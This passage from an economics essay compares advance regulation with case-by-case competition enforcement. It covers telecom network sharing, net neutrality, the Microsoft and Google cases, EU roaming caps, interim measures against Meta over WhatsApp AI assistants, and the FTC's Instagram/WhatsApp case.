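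That total is far less certain than it looks. The 47 and 96 per cent are changes on a logarithmic scale, which match ordinary percentages only when they are small. A fall of 0.47 on that scale is about 37 per cent measured from the higher level and about 60 per cent measured from the lower one. If the average networks in the data represent the position before the rules, the net loss comes to only about €3 billion. If they represent the position afterwards, it is about €28 billion. (Both figures assume 25 countries, which is roughly what the published total implies, although the data cover only 20.)

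The direction of the effect also depends on the method. In an earlier paper with Hans Friederiszick, Grajek and Röller found that access rules reduced competitors' investment in fixed networks but not incumbents'. Grajek and Röller stress that they studied investment, not welfare, so even if the €16.4 billion estimate is correct, it does not show that the rules harmed customers. Some of the missing investment might have gone into duplicate networks that people did not need.

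*Speeding Up the Internet* (Briglauer, Cambini and Grajek, 2018) uses a better measure, the number of fibre lines that incumbents and cable companies installed in 27 EU countries between 2004 and 2014. It includes lines where the last stretch to the home was still copper or cable. The average rent for a copper wire was €11.87 a month. A 12-cent increase was associated with roughly 10 per cent more fibre lines from the incumbent, apparently because more expensive copper made customers and competitors more willing to switch to fibre. A rule that made the incumbent share its fibre was associated with a drop of about 99 per cent in the incumbent's fibre lines. Neither policy had a significant effect on cable companies.

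Taken literally, these results mean that a rent increase of one euro would more than double an incumbent's fibre network, which is hard to believe. The researchers point out that incumbents had almost no fibre in the early years. In their model, having 1,000 lines instead of 100,000 counts the same as having 100,000 instead of 10 million. A 99 per cent effect measured partly on tiny networks is therefore weak evidence about large ones. By the end of 2014 the incumbents owned 42.8 per cent of the EU's fibre lines, almost the same share as the cable companies. The study is still good evidence that fibre-sharing rules discouraged incumbents from building, because the effect is in the direction the risk argument predicts and appears only among the companies that had to share.

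Wallsten's comparison of OECD countries suggests that the details of network-sharing rules matter as much as the decision to require sharing. He found no sign that unbundling increased broadband take-up or speed, and one demanding form of it was associated with lower take-up. But take-up and speed were both higher where competitors could connect their equipment directly to the incumbent's, and lower where the rules made connection harder. Connection had also caused the most trouble in New Zealand.

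### The crash, cable and cheaper equipment

Hausman and Sidak compare the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Canada and Germany, and conclude that mandatory sharing failed in all five. One of their main pieces of evidence is that incumbents invested less. But telecoms companies everywhere had borrowed heavily in the late 1990s, and the telecoms boom collapsed in 2000 and 2001. Deutsche Telekom cut investment in its fixed network from €3.83 billion in 2001 to €1.6 billion in 2003, although Germany had required sharing since 1996. New Zealand's incumbent also cut its investment between 2001 and 2003, years before Parliament ordered full unbundling. If investment fell whether or not sharing was required, the decline is poor evidence against mandatory sharing.

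The crash also distorts the evidence on competitors. Teligent and Winstar, two of the 17 American companies in the sample, filed for bankruptcy in 2001, and two others had failed before the end of 2000. These companies may have failed because the ladder does not work, or because investors stopped lending to companies partway up it. The study ends in 2003, which is too early to determine which explanation is right.

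Cable matters even more when the results are applied to other countries. In June 2003 cable companies supplied 66 per cent of American home broadband, so the telephone companies had a strong competitor whether or not they shared their lines. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom had owned the cable network until 2000, and at the end of 2003 cable and power lines together had 1.5 per cent of the broadband market. The American repeal therefore shows what may happen when a country that already has a second network drops a sharing rule. In Britain, Nardotto and colleagues found that the early gain from competitors came mostly from places without cable, while cable itself raised take-up by about two points throughout. So a country without cable has more to gain from a sharing rule, but it may also have more to lose if the rule discourages the only company able to build fibre from building it.

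Broadband also became cheaper and more useful every year. Take-up in Britain rose from 36.5 to 62.6 per cent of telephone lines during the four years of the study. Someone who compared only the start and end of the period would have attributed the whole 26-point increase to unbundling, about ten times the largest effect that Nardotto and colleagues found when they compared exchanges. The same trend would make almost any policy of the period look successful, including repeal in the United States.

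### Sponsors and their results

In 2009 the FCC commissioned the Berkman Center to review what other countries had learned about broadband. Lenard (2009) complained to the FCC that the draft ignored Hausman and Sidak's paper and a study by Wallsten linking unbundling to lower fibre investment. The Center then reviewed 57 studies. Of 15 statistical papers on take-up, six found that network sharing helped, three found that it hurt, and six had mixed results or found no effect. The Center also objected that the fibre study seemed to describe 27 countries but mostly reflected events in Lithuania and Estonia.

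Companies with a direct commercial interest paid for 13 of the 23 papers on investment, and 12 of those supported the sponsor's position, though a company may prefer to hire economists who already agree with it. Sometimes the sponsor's interest is hard to identify. Vodafone, which commissioned Hausman and Sidak's paper, owned most of Arcor, a competitor of Deutsche Telekom in Germany that would seem to benefit from sharing. But Vodafone also owned mobile networks that it presumably did not want to share.

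The Center preferred detailed case studies to statistics and concluded from them that sharing had helped many countries. Two foundations supported the project, according to the Berkman Center's *Broadband Review*, so no telecoms company funded it. But case studies leave a lot to the writer's judgement. The Center dismissed Hausman and Sidak's five countries as places where sharing had been weak or contested, and a defender of the policy could say that about any country where sharing disappointed. Harvard Law School's *Berkman broadband study stresses open access* notes that the FCC did not use the findings in its National Broadband Plan.

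Detailed studies within one country deserve more weight than comparisons between countries, because they hold national law, the economy and the incumbent constant. They show that customers gained modestly from the sharing of existing networks. The evidence that sharing discourages companies from building new fibre is plausible but much less precise. Together, these findings favour a sharing rule that covers old copper and treats new fibre more lightly. The United States adopted roughly that policy in 2003.

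### Keeping a telephone number

Another advance rule in the 1996 Act, *number portability*, caused far less trouble. It required local telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they changed company. After several postponements, the FCC applied the same rule to mobile phones from November 2003.

Suppose a customer would pay $50 to avoid telling everyone a new phone number. A competitor with equally good service must then undercut the old company by more than $4 a month for a year before switching is worthwhile. The old company has done nothing wrong, so a competition authority that waited for misconduct would never remove this obstacle. No single company could easily remove it either, because customers can keep their numbers only if all companies route calls to their new provider.

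Number portability costs companies money because they must maintain a shared record of who serves each number and check it when they connect calls. But regulators do not have to estimate what a network is worth or how likely an investment is to pay off, and the rule does not take income from a company that builds something new. Companies that build their own networks benefit as much as those that rent the incumbent's, because both need to attract the incumbent's customers.

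### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for faster delivery. Supporters worry about foreclosure, where a provider uses its network to shut out rivals. For example, a cable company that sells television could slow a rival's video service, and customers might blame the video service. Opponents reply that such cases are rare, that competition law can handle them, and that a general ban might also stop useful arrangements.

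In the United States, the net neutrality dispute became an explicit choice between early rules and later enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law case by case, but it has no power over *common carriers*, companies that, like telephone companies, must serve everybody on fair terms. If the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classifies broadband as common carriage, it can write rules in advance, and the FTC loses its authority over the service. Otherwise, the FTC can bring cases after the fact.

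The classification has changed repeatedly:

- In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as common carriage and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority. An appeals court upheld the order the next year.
- In 2017 a new FCC majority voted to repeal the bans. It kept a duty to disclose network practices and left misconduct to the FTC.
- In April 2024 the FCC voted to restore the rules, but a court suspended them before they could take effect.
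- In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the 2024 order, holding that the law did not allow the FCC to classify broadband as common carriage.

The 2015 rules were in force for only about three years, while a network lasts for decades. Investors had good reason to expect the rules to change again, so studies of the period measure the effect of rules that few people thought were permanent.

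The FCC argued in 2015 that common carrier status had "at most, an indirect effect" on investment. It pointed to the growth of mobile phones under similar rules from 1994 to 2009, to DSL before 2005, and to a January 2015 auction of mobile licences, when bidders knew the new rules were coming. Hazlett and Wright (2016), in *The Effect of Regulation on Broadband Markets*, re-examined these examples. They found that the apparent gains disappeared once they adjusted for inflation or general economic trends, and that mobile and broadband markets had grown notably after deregulation. Wright was an FTC commissioner until 2015.

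The first finding weakens the FCC's case but does not show that the rules reduced investment, because it finds no effect rather than a negative one. The second has the same problem as the DSL study, since broadband was growing quickly under every set of rules. Neither side's examples compare similar places with and without the 2015 rules, which applied to the whole country at once.

Contrary to the worst predictions about repeal, the large providers did not block websites or sell fast lanes on a wide scale after the bans ended in June 2018. But the repeal was not a clean test of leaving everything to the FTC, because California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018 and began enforcing it in 2021. Providers also knew that obvious abuses would help bring the federal rules back, much as Telecom in New Zealand knew that ministers could impose price controls.

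Case-by-case enforcement was also slow. In October 2014 the FTC sued AT&T for slowing the connections of mobile customers who had bought unlimited data. AT&T argued that it was a common carrier and so outside the FTC's authority, and the courts took until 2018 to reject that argument. The company settled for $60 million in November 2019.

If providers had little wish to block websites, the ban on blocking placed little burden on them and prevented little blocking. Common carrier status could have burdened them more by also allowing the FCC to regulate prices or order network sharing. The FCC said in 2015 that it would not do either, but a later commission could have reversed that decision.

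## Microsoft, Google and mobile roaming: competition cases that took years

The FTC's case against AT&T over slowed mobile data took five years, which is fairly quick for a dispute of this kind. The table shows how long five larger disputes took, from the first known complaint or official inquiry until a remedy took effect. This measure makes the authorities look better than they should, because a remedy can take effect and still change very little.

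| Dispute | Complaint or inquiry | Remedy took effect | Time | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's browser (US) | August 1996 | November 2002 | 6 years 3 months | Netscape fell from about 80 per cent of browser use to a few per cent |
| Microsoft's server software (EU) | December 1998 | October 2007 | 8 years 10 months | Microsoft's share, about 20 per cent in 1996, reached about 60 per cent by 2001 |
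| Google Shopping (EU) | November 2009 | September 2017 | 7 years 10 months | Rival sites' traffic fell by 30 to 90 per cent |
| Google search (US) | 2011; lawsuit in October 2020 | Mid-2026, under appeal | About 15 years, or 5½ from the lawsuit | Google's share of searches rose from about 80 to about 90 per cent |
| Roaming charges (EU) | January 2000 | June 2007 | 7 years 5 months | Travellers paid about €1.15 a minute, against a later cap of €0.49 |

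### Microsoft and the browser

In the mid-1990s Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 per cent of personal computers. Developers wrote programs for Windows because most people had it, and people bought it because it ran the most programs. Netscape's browser, Navigator, threatened Windows's dominance because developers might one day write programs that ran in a browser on any computer. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, built it into Windows, and used contracts to stop computer makers and internet providers from favouring Navigator.

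Netscape's lawyers complained to the Justice Department in August 1996. The department and twenty states filed their main lawsuit in May 1998, and in June 2000 the trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. A year later an appeals court upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but threw out the breakup. The department settled in November 2001, and a court approved the settlement a year later. The settlement required Microsoft to let computer makers install and promote rival browsers, and to license the protocols that Windows used to communicate with servers, the machines that store files and run printers for an office.

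The settlement came too late for Netscape, which had agreed in November 1998 to sell itself to AOL. Microsoft paid AOL $750 million in 2003 to end a private lawsuit over the damage to Netscape. By then Internet Explorer had more than 90 per cent of browser use. It later lost most of that to Firefox and Google's Chrome, but this is weak evidence that the settlement worked, because most Firefox users downloaded the browser themselves and could have done so without the settlement. Windows kept its share of personal computers. In 2007 a group of states led by California told the court that the settlement had done little for competition, and the Justice Department replied that it had not been designed to reduce Windows' share. Microsoft was so late in documenting its protocols that the court extended parts of the settlement, due to end in 2007, until 2011.

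### Microsoft's server software

Sun Microsystems complained to the European Commission in December 1998 that Microsoft was withholding technical information that Sun's server software needed to work smoothly with Windows computers. The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ruled against Microsoft in March 2004, fined it €497 million and ordered it to disclose the information. Microsoft and the Commission then argued for three and a half years about the quality of Microsoft's documents and the price it charged for them. Microsoft gave way in October 2007, a month after an EU court upheld the decision, and cut its fee to a single payment of €10,000.

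The harm was probably real. Christos Genakos, Kai-Uwe Kühn and John Van Reenen (2018), in *Leveraging Monopoly Power by Degrading Interoperability*, estimated demand for computers and servers and found that Microsoft stood to gain from making rival servers work badly with Windows, especially around 2000. Kühn and Van Reenen had previously consulted for Sun. If these estimates are right, the incentive was strongest early in the Commission's investigation, several years before the disclosure order had any effect.

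Another part of the 2004 decision failed. The Commission made Microsoft offer a version of Windows without its media player, but let it charge the same price for both versions. By 2006 Microsoft had received orders for 1,787 copies, about 0.005 per cent of its European sales of Windows XP.

### Did the cases hold Microsoft back while Google grew?

Some people think the most valuable effect of the Microsoft cases was to protect Google, which was founded in 1998 and barely existed when the cases began. For years most of Google's users reached it through Internet Explorer, and Microsoft could have made its own search engine hard to avoid, as it had done with its browser. According to this argument, Microsoft held back because the government was watching.

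Some direct evidence supports this. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista made it hard to use rival programs for searching a computer's own files, and Microsoft agreed to change Vista under pressure from the officials who oversaw the settlement. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted him, and that without it people would be using Microsoft's phone software instead of Google's Android. But this explanation is flattering to him, because it blames the lawsuit for Microsoft's loss of the phone market. Microsoft also spent heavily on search from the mid-2000s and still lost to Google, so Google might have won even without the lawsuit.

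Nobody has found a good way to estimate how Google would have done without the cases. If the argument is even partly right, though, the years in the table overstate the harm from delay, because some of the benefit came before any remedy did. That benefit would also have come outside the market at issue in the lawsuit, much as Bell's free patents had helped other industries more than the telephone equipment industry.

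### Google Shopping

A comparison shopping service lists the prices that different shops charge for a product, and usually earns a fee when a shopper clicks through to a shop. Google ran one of these services and also sent its rivals most of their visitors. From 2008 it put its own results in a box at the top of the search page, while its algorithms pushed rival services down the list, often to the second page, where hardly anybody looks. Rivals lost visitors and became less attractive to shops, so they had fewer offers to show their remaining visitors.

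Foundem, a small British service, complained in November 2009, and the Commission opened its investigation a year later. Google offered commitments three times, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling, and the failed negotiations took up much of the period to 2014. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to treat rival services no less favourably than its own, but left Google to decide how. Google made its shopping service a separate business and held auctions in which that business and its rivals could bid for places in the box.

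The two sides measure the result differently. McSherry, in *Supporting a dynamic online shopping industry in Europe*, gives Google's view that the system works, since more than 700 groups of comparison services place advertisements and win billions of clicks. An early count by the data firm Searchmetrics supported this view, finding that outside services' share of the box had grown from 1 or 2 per cent to 32 per cent during 2018, according to Search Engine Land's *Report Google PLA antitrust remedy turning comparison engines into agencies*. But traditional comparison sites supplied only 9 of those 32 points, and marketing agencies placing advertisements for shops supplied the rest, according to socPub's *Searchmetrics Google Shopping Study Reveals "Fake" Competition for Ads* (2018).

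*Google's (Non-) Compliance with the EU Shopping Decision* (Hoppner, 2020) is the most detailed study of traffic, using data from 25 comparison services between June 2017 and June 2020. Their free traffic from Google search did not grow overall and fell by 1.5 per cent on desktop computers. Their profit on this traffic fell by 51.4 per cent. Their profit on clicks they had to buy in Google's shopping box was less than half their profit on free traffic, and it fell by 46.5 per cent as auction prices rose.

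Out of every 1,000 clicks in the box in 2020, about 470 went to advertisements placed by companies other than Google's service. Nearly all of those clicks took the shopper straight to a shop. By Hoppner's estimate, fewer than 5 in 1,000 led to a rival comparison site. Google can therefore correctly say that other companies win a large share of the clicks, even though comparison sites get almost no visitors from the box. The Commission's original complaint was that Google had diverted visitors from comparison sites, so the share of clicks that reaches those sites is the better test of the remedy.

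Hoppner was a partner at Hausfeld, a law firm that has acted for Google's rivals, and the 25 services commissioned the analysis, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Rivals Accuse Google Shopping Of Not Playing Fair*. The study shows that traffic did not recover, but it has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much traffic a better remedy would have restored. Shoppers were moving to Amazon and to phones in those years, which would have hurt comparison sites even under a perfect remedy.

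Others came to similar conclusions about the remedy. A Commission official who led the investigation had called it a success, but MacLeod (2019), in *EU's antitrust chief says Google's shopping remedy not working*, reported that by November 2019 Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, thought it did not appear to be working. Scott Morton and van den Boom (2025), in *Are competition authorities equipped to combat entrenched digital monopolies?*, consider it a failure. They blame the Commission for letting Google help design the remedy when Google knew far more about the market. They also blame EU law, which requires a remedy to be proportionate to the offence. Because the Commission had defined the offence narrowly, it could demand only a narrow remedy. Scott Morton is an expert witness for British advertisers who are suing Google.

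McSherry argues that the Commission would have acted if the system were unfair. But the Commission may have held back because it doubted its legal power to demand more, so its inaction doesn't show that rivals were getting equal treatment.

Google had to comply from September 2017, while its appeals were still going on. The fourteen years that critics often cite is therefore misleading, because it runs from the opening of the investigation in 2010 to the final judgment in September 2024. How long rivals waited depends on whether the remedy worked. If it did, they waited just under eight years from Foundem's complaint; otherwise they waited at least until March 2024, when Google had to start complying with the Digital Markets Act's ban on favouring its own services in search rankings. The appeals mainly delayed compensation. Scott Morton and van den Boom report that claimants are seeking at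 least €12 billion, which is not a measure of their losses. In November 2025 a Berlin court awarded two German services about €572 million, including interest, far less than they had asked for.

The Commission's next case against Google, about its Android phone software, followed the same pattern. After the 2018 decision, Google showed new users a list of search engines to choose from, but made rivals bid for places on it. Ending the auction took about three years of talks. Scott Morton and van den Boom cite an estimate that the choice screen changed market shares by less than ten percentage points, and perhaps by only two.

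### The American search case

The FTC investigated Google from 2011 and closed its inquiry into search in January 2013 without suing, although its staff had warned that some of Google's practices would harm consumers and innovation. In October 2020 the Justice Department and a group of states sued over contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion for such defaults in 2021. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly.

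In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default positions. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He held back partly because AI chatbots had become serious competitors to search engines since the lawsuit began in 2020. This can support arguments for both early and late intervention. A source of competition had emerged that nobody had considered in 2020, so a breakup then might have been a mistake. But Google had also kept its profits and its defaults for another five years.

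The final judgment came in December 2025 and runs for six years. Most of its duties were due to begin 180 days later, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing, and the government appealed in February for stronger remedies. The states want to ban Google from paying for default positions. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026. In late October they were still disputing how to carry out the original order.

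American courts rarely undo a company's market position once the company has grown this large. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have tried three times in recent years to break up large technology companies and failed each time.

### Roaming charges

When a customer makes a call abroad, the phone uses a foreign network, which charges the customer's home operator a wholesale price. The home operator adds a margin and bills the customer. Few people choose an operator for its roaming prices, and in the early 2000s hardly anybody could choose which foreign network carried the call, so neither operator had much reason to charge less.

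The Commission opened an inquiry into roaming in January 2000 and searched the offices of British and German operators in July 2001. In 2004 and 2005 it formally accused O2 and Vodafone in Britain, and T-Mobile and Vodafone in Germany, of charging excessive wholesale prices. In July 2006 it proposed a law instead of deciding the cases. The first EU Roaming Regulation came into force on 30 June 2007 and capped the price of a call made abroad at €0.49 a minute before tax. The Commission closed the cases less than three weeks later.

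The roaming law went from proposal to price cap in under a year, while the cases had produced nothing in seven years. It also covered every operator in the EU, not just the four in the cases. It was faster partly because legislators only had to choose a number and could avoid the hardest question in the cases, which was whether a particular company's past prices were illegally high. Operators challenged the regulation in court, but the cap stayed in force during the challenge, and the Court of Justice upheld it in 2010.

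The Commission put the average price of a roaming call before the cap at about €1.15 a minute, so the cap cut it by at least 57 per cent. If the cap had applied from 2000, a traveller who made an hour of calls a year would have saved about €40 annually, or nearly €300 over the seven and a half years of inquiry. This is probably an overestimate, because operators had higher costs in 2000 and may not have been able to afford the 2007 cap then.

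Text message prices suggest that the price of roaming calls would not have fallen without the 2007 cap. The cap covered calls but not texts, and the average price of a text sent from abroad stayed near €0.29 until a second regulation capped it at €0.11 in 2009. This comparison is better than most because the same companies were serving the same travellers. However, operators tended to charge close to the maximum for calls, so the cap lowered prices without producing much competition.

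The best objection to the cap is that operators may recover the lost income elsewhere, for example from customers who never travel, which economists call the *waterbed effect*. *Testing the "Waterbed" Effect in Mobile Telephony* (Genakos and Valletti, 2011) found this effect for the fee that mobile networks charge other networks for connecting calls to their customers. When regulators cut that fee by about 10 per cent, mobile customers' bills rose by about 5 per cent. The headline savings from the roaming cap leave out any such effect, though it was probably smaller because roaming was a much smaller part of most operators' income.

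### The defence of slow cases

Bradshaw, Herrick and Jabouin (2023), antitrust lawyers at O'Melveny & Myers, argue in *Upping the "Ante" on Competition Regulation* for examining evidence after the fact because nobody can predict how technology markets will develop. In slow cases, courts did correct some mistakes. An American appeals court rejected the breakup of Microsoft and removed the judge who had ordered it, partly because he had given secret interviews to reporters during the trial. In 2022 an EU court rejected part of the Commission's decision against Google over Android, on payments to phone makers, and in 2024 it annulled the decision against Google's AdSense advertising contracts.

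But courts took five years to correct the AdSense decision, so slow review can prolong a false positive as well as a false negative. Much of the delay in these cases had little to do with testing evidence. In Google Shopping, the Commission and Google spent years on settlement talks that failed, and in the server case the parties spent more than three years negotiating over documents and prices after the Commission's decision. Quicker negotiations would have saved time in both cases without making the findings less reliable.

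The first case of its kind also produces knowledge that later cases can use. The Commission had to work out how search traffic affects other businesses before it could show that Google had done anything wrong, and Scott Morton and van den Boom think the later Android case benefited from that work. They suggest that American courts could likewise learn from Europe's failed remedies. However, comparison sites bore much of the harm while the Commission was learning.

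The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Microsoft apparently became more careful. But Google, which had complained about Microsoft's use of defaults, later paid phone makers for default positions. In 2020 the Justice Department accused it of copying Microsoft's methods. A company may reasonably expect to gain more from ten years of illegal conduct than it will pay in fines.

### Interim measures

An authority can also act before it has finished a case. EU law allows the Commission to impose *interim measures* if a company appears to have broken competition law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The company must then change its conduct while the investigation continues. American courts can issue preliminary injunctions for a similar purpose.

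The early record of interim orders was poor. In December 1997 an American judge ordered Microsoft to offer Windows without Internet Explorer while an earlier lawsuit continued, but an appeals court overturned the order six months later. In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales in Germany, to license its map of sales districts to competitors. An EU judge suspended the order within weeks because the legal theory was doubtful and forcing IMS to share its map might itself have done irreparable harm. The Commission withdrew the order in 2003.

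It did not use the power again until 2019, when it ordered the chip maker Broadcom to stop enforcing exclusivity terms with six customers. The order came less than four months after the investigation opened. Broadcom agreed to a settlement a year later, so the whole case lasted about fifteen months.

The next order concerned AI assistants on WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's system for businesses, which left only its own. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation in December, and Meta let rivals back in March 2026 for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access. This order came six months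 after the investigation opened, whereas the first order in Google Shopping took more than six years.

Meta said it would appeal. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports its objection that OpenAI and other very large companies will get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for. The objection has some force, because OpenAI can reach people through its own app. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, mentions smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which probably have more to lose without access to WhatsApp. The order can last until June 2029, so if the Commission is wrong, Meta could have to provide free access for three years before anybody establishes that it did nothing illegal.

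Compass Lexecon's *AI* (2026), an article by an economic consultancy, suggests that interim measures can give case-by-case enforcement some of the benefits of advance rules. The Meta order supports this for disputes in which a company has withdrawn something it used to provide. The Commission could restore Meta's old terms without having to set a price, a problem the New Zealand courts failed to solve in Clear v Telecom.

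Interim measures would have been harder to use against Google in 2010. Nobody had yet established that a search engine broke the law by favouring its own shopping results, so the Commission would have struggled to show an infringement at first sight. It also had no previously agreed terms to restore, and an order to rank rivals fairly would have required someone to define a fair ranking.

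## Instagram, WhatsApp and other acquisitions that are hard to undo

The European Commission could tell Meta to restore its old terms for WhatsApp because those terms had existed a few months earlier. An acquisition is harder to reverse because the buyer moves people between teams and combines systems. Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and had moved it onto its own data centres by 2014. This integration raises *k*, the cost of reversal in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model. Authorities therefore review mergers in advance, when blocking a deal only means keeping two separate companies apart.

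An authority that reviews a merger in advance has to predict its effects, and the most important targets can be very small. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it.

### What regulators knew in 2012 and 2014

Instagram was eighteen months old and had about 30 million users when Facebook offered $1 billion in cash and shares for it. Investors had just valued it at about $500 million. Facebook's share price then fell, so the deal was worth about $748 million by the time American regulators finished their review, according to the Associated Press (2012).

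Britain's Office of Fair Trading (OFT) closed its case on 14 August 2012 (OFT, *Facebook / Instagram Inc*, 2012). It found many other photo apps and did not think Instagram was especially well placed to compete with Facebook for advertising. That was a fair assessment, since Instagram had never sold an advertisement. Eight days later, the FTC (2012) closed its investigation by five votes to none.

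The FTC closed its investigation of Facebook's Instagram acquisition without approving the deal, although people often say it did. In letters quoted in Mallesons' *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook's Instagram acquisition to go ahead* (2012), the agency told the companies that no further action was warranted "at this time", and that closing the case did not mean it had found the deal lawful. American law lets the agency sue later.

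Some of the best evidence about Facebook's motives became public only in 2020, when a congressional committee published internal Facebook emails. In February 2012, Facebook's finance chief asked Mark Zuckerberg whether the point of buying companies like Instagram was to neutralise a potential competitor or to improve Facebook's own products. Zuckerberg answered that it was a combination of the two. Less than an hour later, he wrote again that he had not meant to suggest buying them to stop them competing.

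In 2014 Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp had about 450 million users but so little revenue that the deal fell below the EU's thresholds for review, and the Commission examined it only because Facebook asked for one European review instead of several national ones. The Commission cleared the deal that October, partly because people could easily use several messaging apps at once. Facebook had said it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. When WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it would link those accounts, the Commission investigated, and in 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information. It left the clearance in place because it had also considered the possibility of matching and would have cleared the deal anyway.

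### The FTC's case against Meta

The FTC sued in December 2020, more than eight years after it had allowed the Instagram deal. It argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC counted only Snapchat and the much smaller MeWe as competitors in this market. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because it gave almost no support for the claim of monopoly, allowed a revised one to proceed in 2022, and held a six-week trial in spring 2025. He ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

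Boasberg's ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), depends heavily on timing. The FTC had sued under a law covering any company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules, so Boasberg held that the agency had to prove that Meta was a monopolist in 2025. He thought that letting the FTC act against the lingering effects of past violations might be "a sensible statutory scheme", but Congress had not passed one.

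By 2025 Meta's apps had changed a great deal. Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. They mostly watched short videos by strangers, chosen by an algorithm, as people do on TikTok.

Several experiments suggested that users would readily switch between these apps. John List, an economist testifying for Meta, tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. He compared each app's share of the freed time with its usual share of the person's phone use. Among people who cut back on Instagram, TikTok gained 2.7 times its usual share and YouTube 2.5 times. Snapchat, which the FTC agreed was a competitor, gained 2.1 times. India's ban on TikTok in 2020 showed switching in the other direction, from TikTok to Instagram. Nine months later Indians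 were spending 150 per cent more time on Instagram, compared with about 25 per cent more in a weighted average of similar countries without a ban.

Boasberg concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market, which left Meta with about 30 per cent of the time people spent on apps in that market. Without YouTube, Meta's share would have been 54 per cent, well below the shares of 75 per cent or more in every case where the Supreme Court has found a monopoly. He accepted that personal social networking "may have been" a separate market in 2012, in 2014, or even when the FTC sued in 2020. His 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether the case could proceed had not mentioned TikTok.

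### Measuring competition after a merger

In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*, six economists (Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and colleagues, 2026) ask the appeals court to overturn this ruling. They argue that Boasberg committed the *Cellophane fallacy*, named after a 1956 case about the packaging maker du Pont.

Suppose competition would hold a social network to 5 advertisements an hour, and a monopolist shows 10. It stops at 10 because an eleventh would drive too many people to TikTok. An economist who studies the network at that point will see users ready to leave and may conclude that TikTok keeps it in check, even though TikTok did not stop the number of advertisements from doubling. To find out whether the network has a monopoly, the economist would have to start from 5, but after a merger nobody can observe how many advertisements the network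 would have shown under competition.

When Facebook showed some users no advertisements, they spent only 7 per cent more time on it. Boasberg took this to mean that people hardly mind advertisements. Salop and colleagues reply that the result is also consistent with monopoly, because a company gains little by improving a service that people will use anyway. They also point out that when List's participants cut back on Facebook, they turned to Instagram more than to any other app, relative to normal use (a ratio of 4). Facebook had therefore bought what was still its closest substitute.

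The FTC raised the Cellophane fallacy at trial but did not persuade Boasberg. The objection weakens the evidence from the experiments, and he conceded that none of them directly measured how users would respond to a small, lasting fall in quality. However, it does not prove that a separate market for friends' posts still existed in 2025, and the FTC had the burden of proof.

The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. In its opening brief, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), the FTC says no other court has required it to prove a violation as of the date of the decision. Meta calls the FTC's reading of the law unprecedented, according to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026). In *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026), the Washington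 Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that supports Meta, attributes the lawsuit to "regulator's remorse". The FTC was still pressing its appeal in early October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

The Texas Office of the Attorney General (2026), in a brief for 28 states and the District of Columbia, proposes a compromise in which courts would use the facts at the time of the complaint to decide whether a company broke the law, and the facts at the time of judgment to choose the remedy. The brief lists earlier cases that worked this way. In one of them, which Boasberg relied on, the complaint came in 2009 and the court looked at market shares from 2006 to 2009. Many states have their own reason to care about timing, because they sued over the same acquisitions in 2020 and Boasberg dismissed their case for waiting too long.

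### Did the clearances do any harm?

Boasberg did not decide whether buying Instagram had harmed anybody, because the case failed without a current monopoly. Answering that question would require estimating what Instagram would have become on its own.

After Facebook bought Instagram, it supplied engineers, spam filters and a system for selling advertisements, and Instagram grew from 30 million users to a billion by 2018. Meta's defenders credit Facebook with that success, but Instagram was already growing very fast before the sale and had investors willing to pay for more growth. Facebook paid twice the investors' valuation, but that doesn't show which side is right. It may have paid that much because it could make Instagram more valuable, or because an independent Instagram would have taken a lot of its business. Boasberg found that both apps had improved over the years, but left open the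 possibility that they would have improved more with stronger competition.

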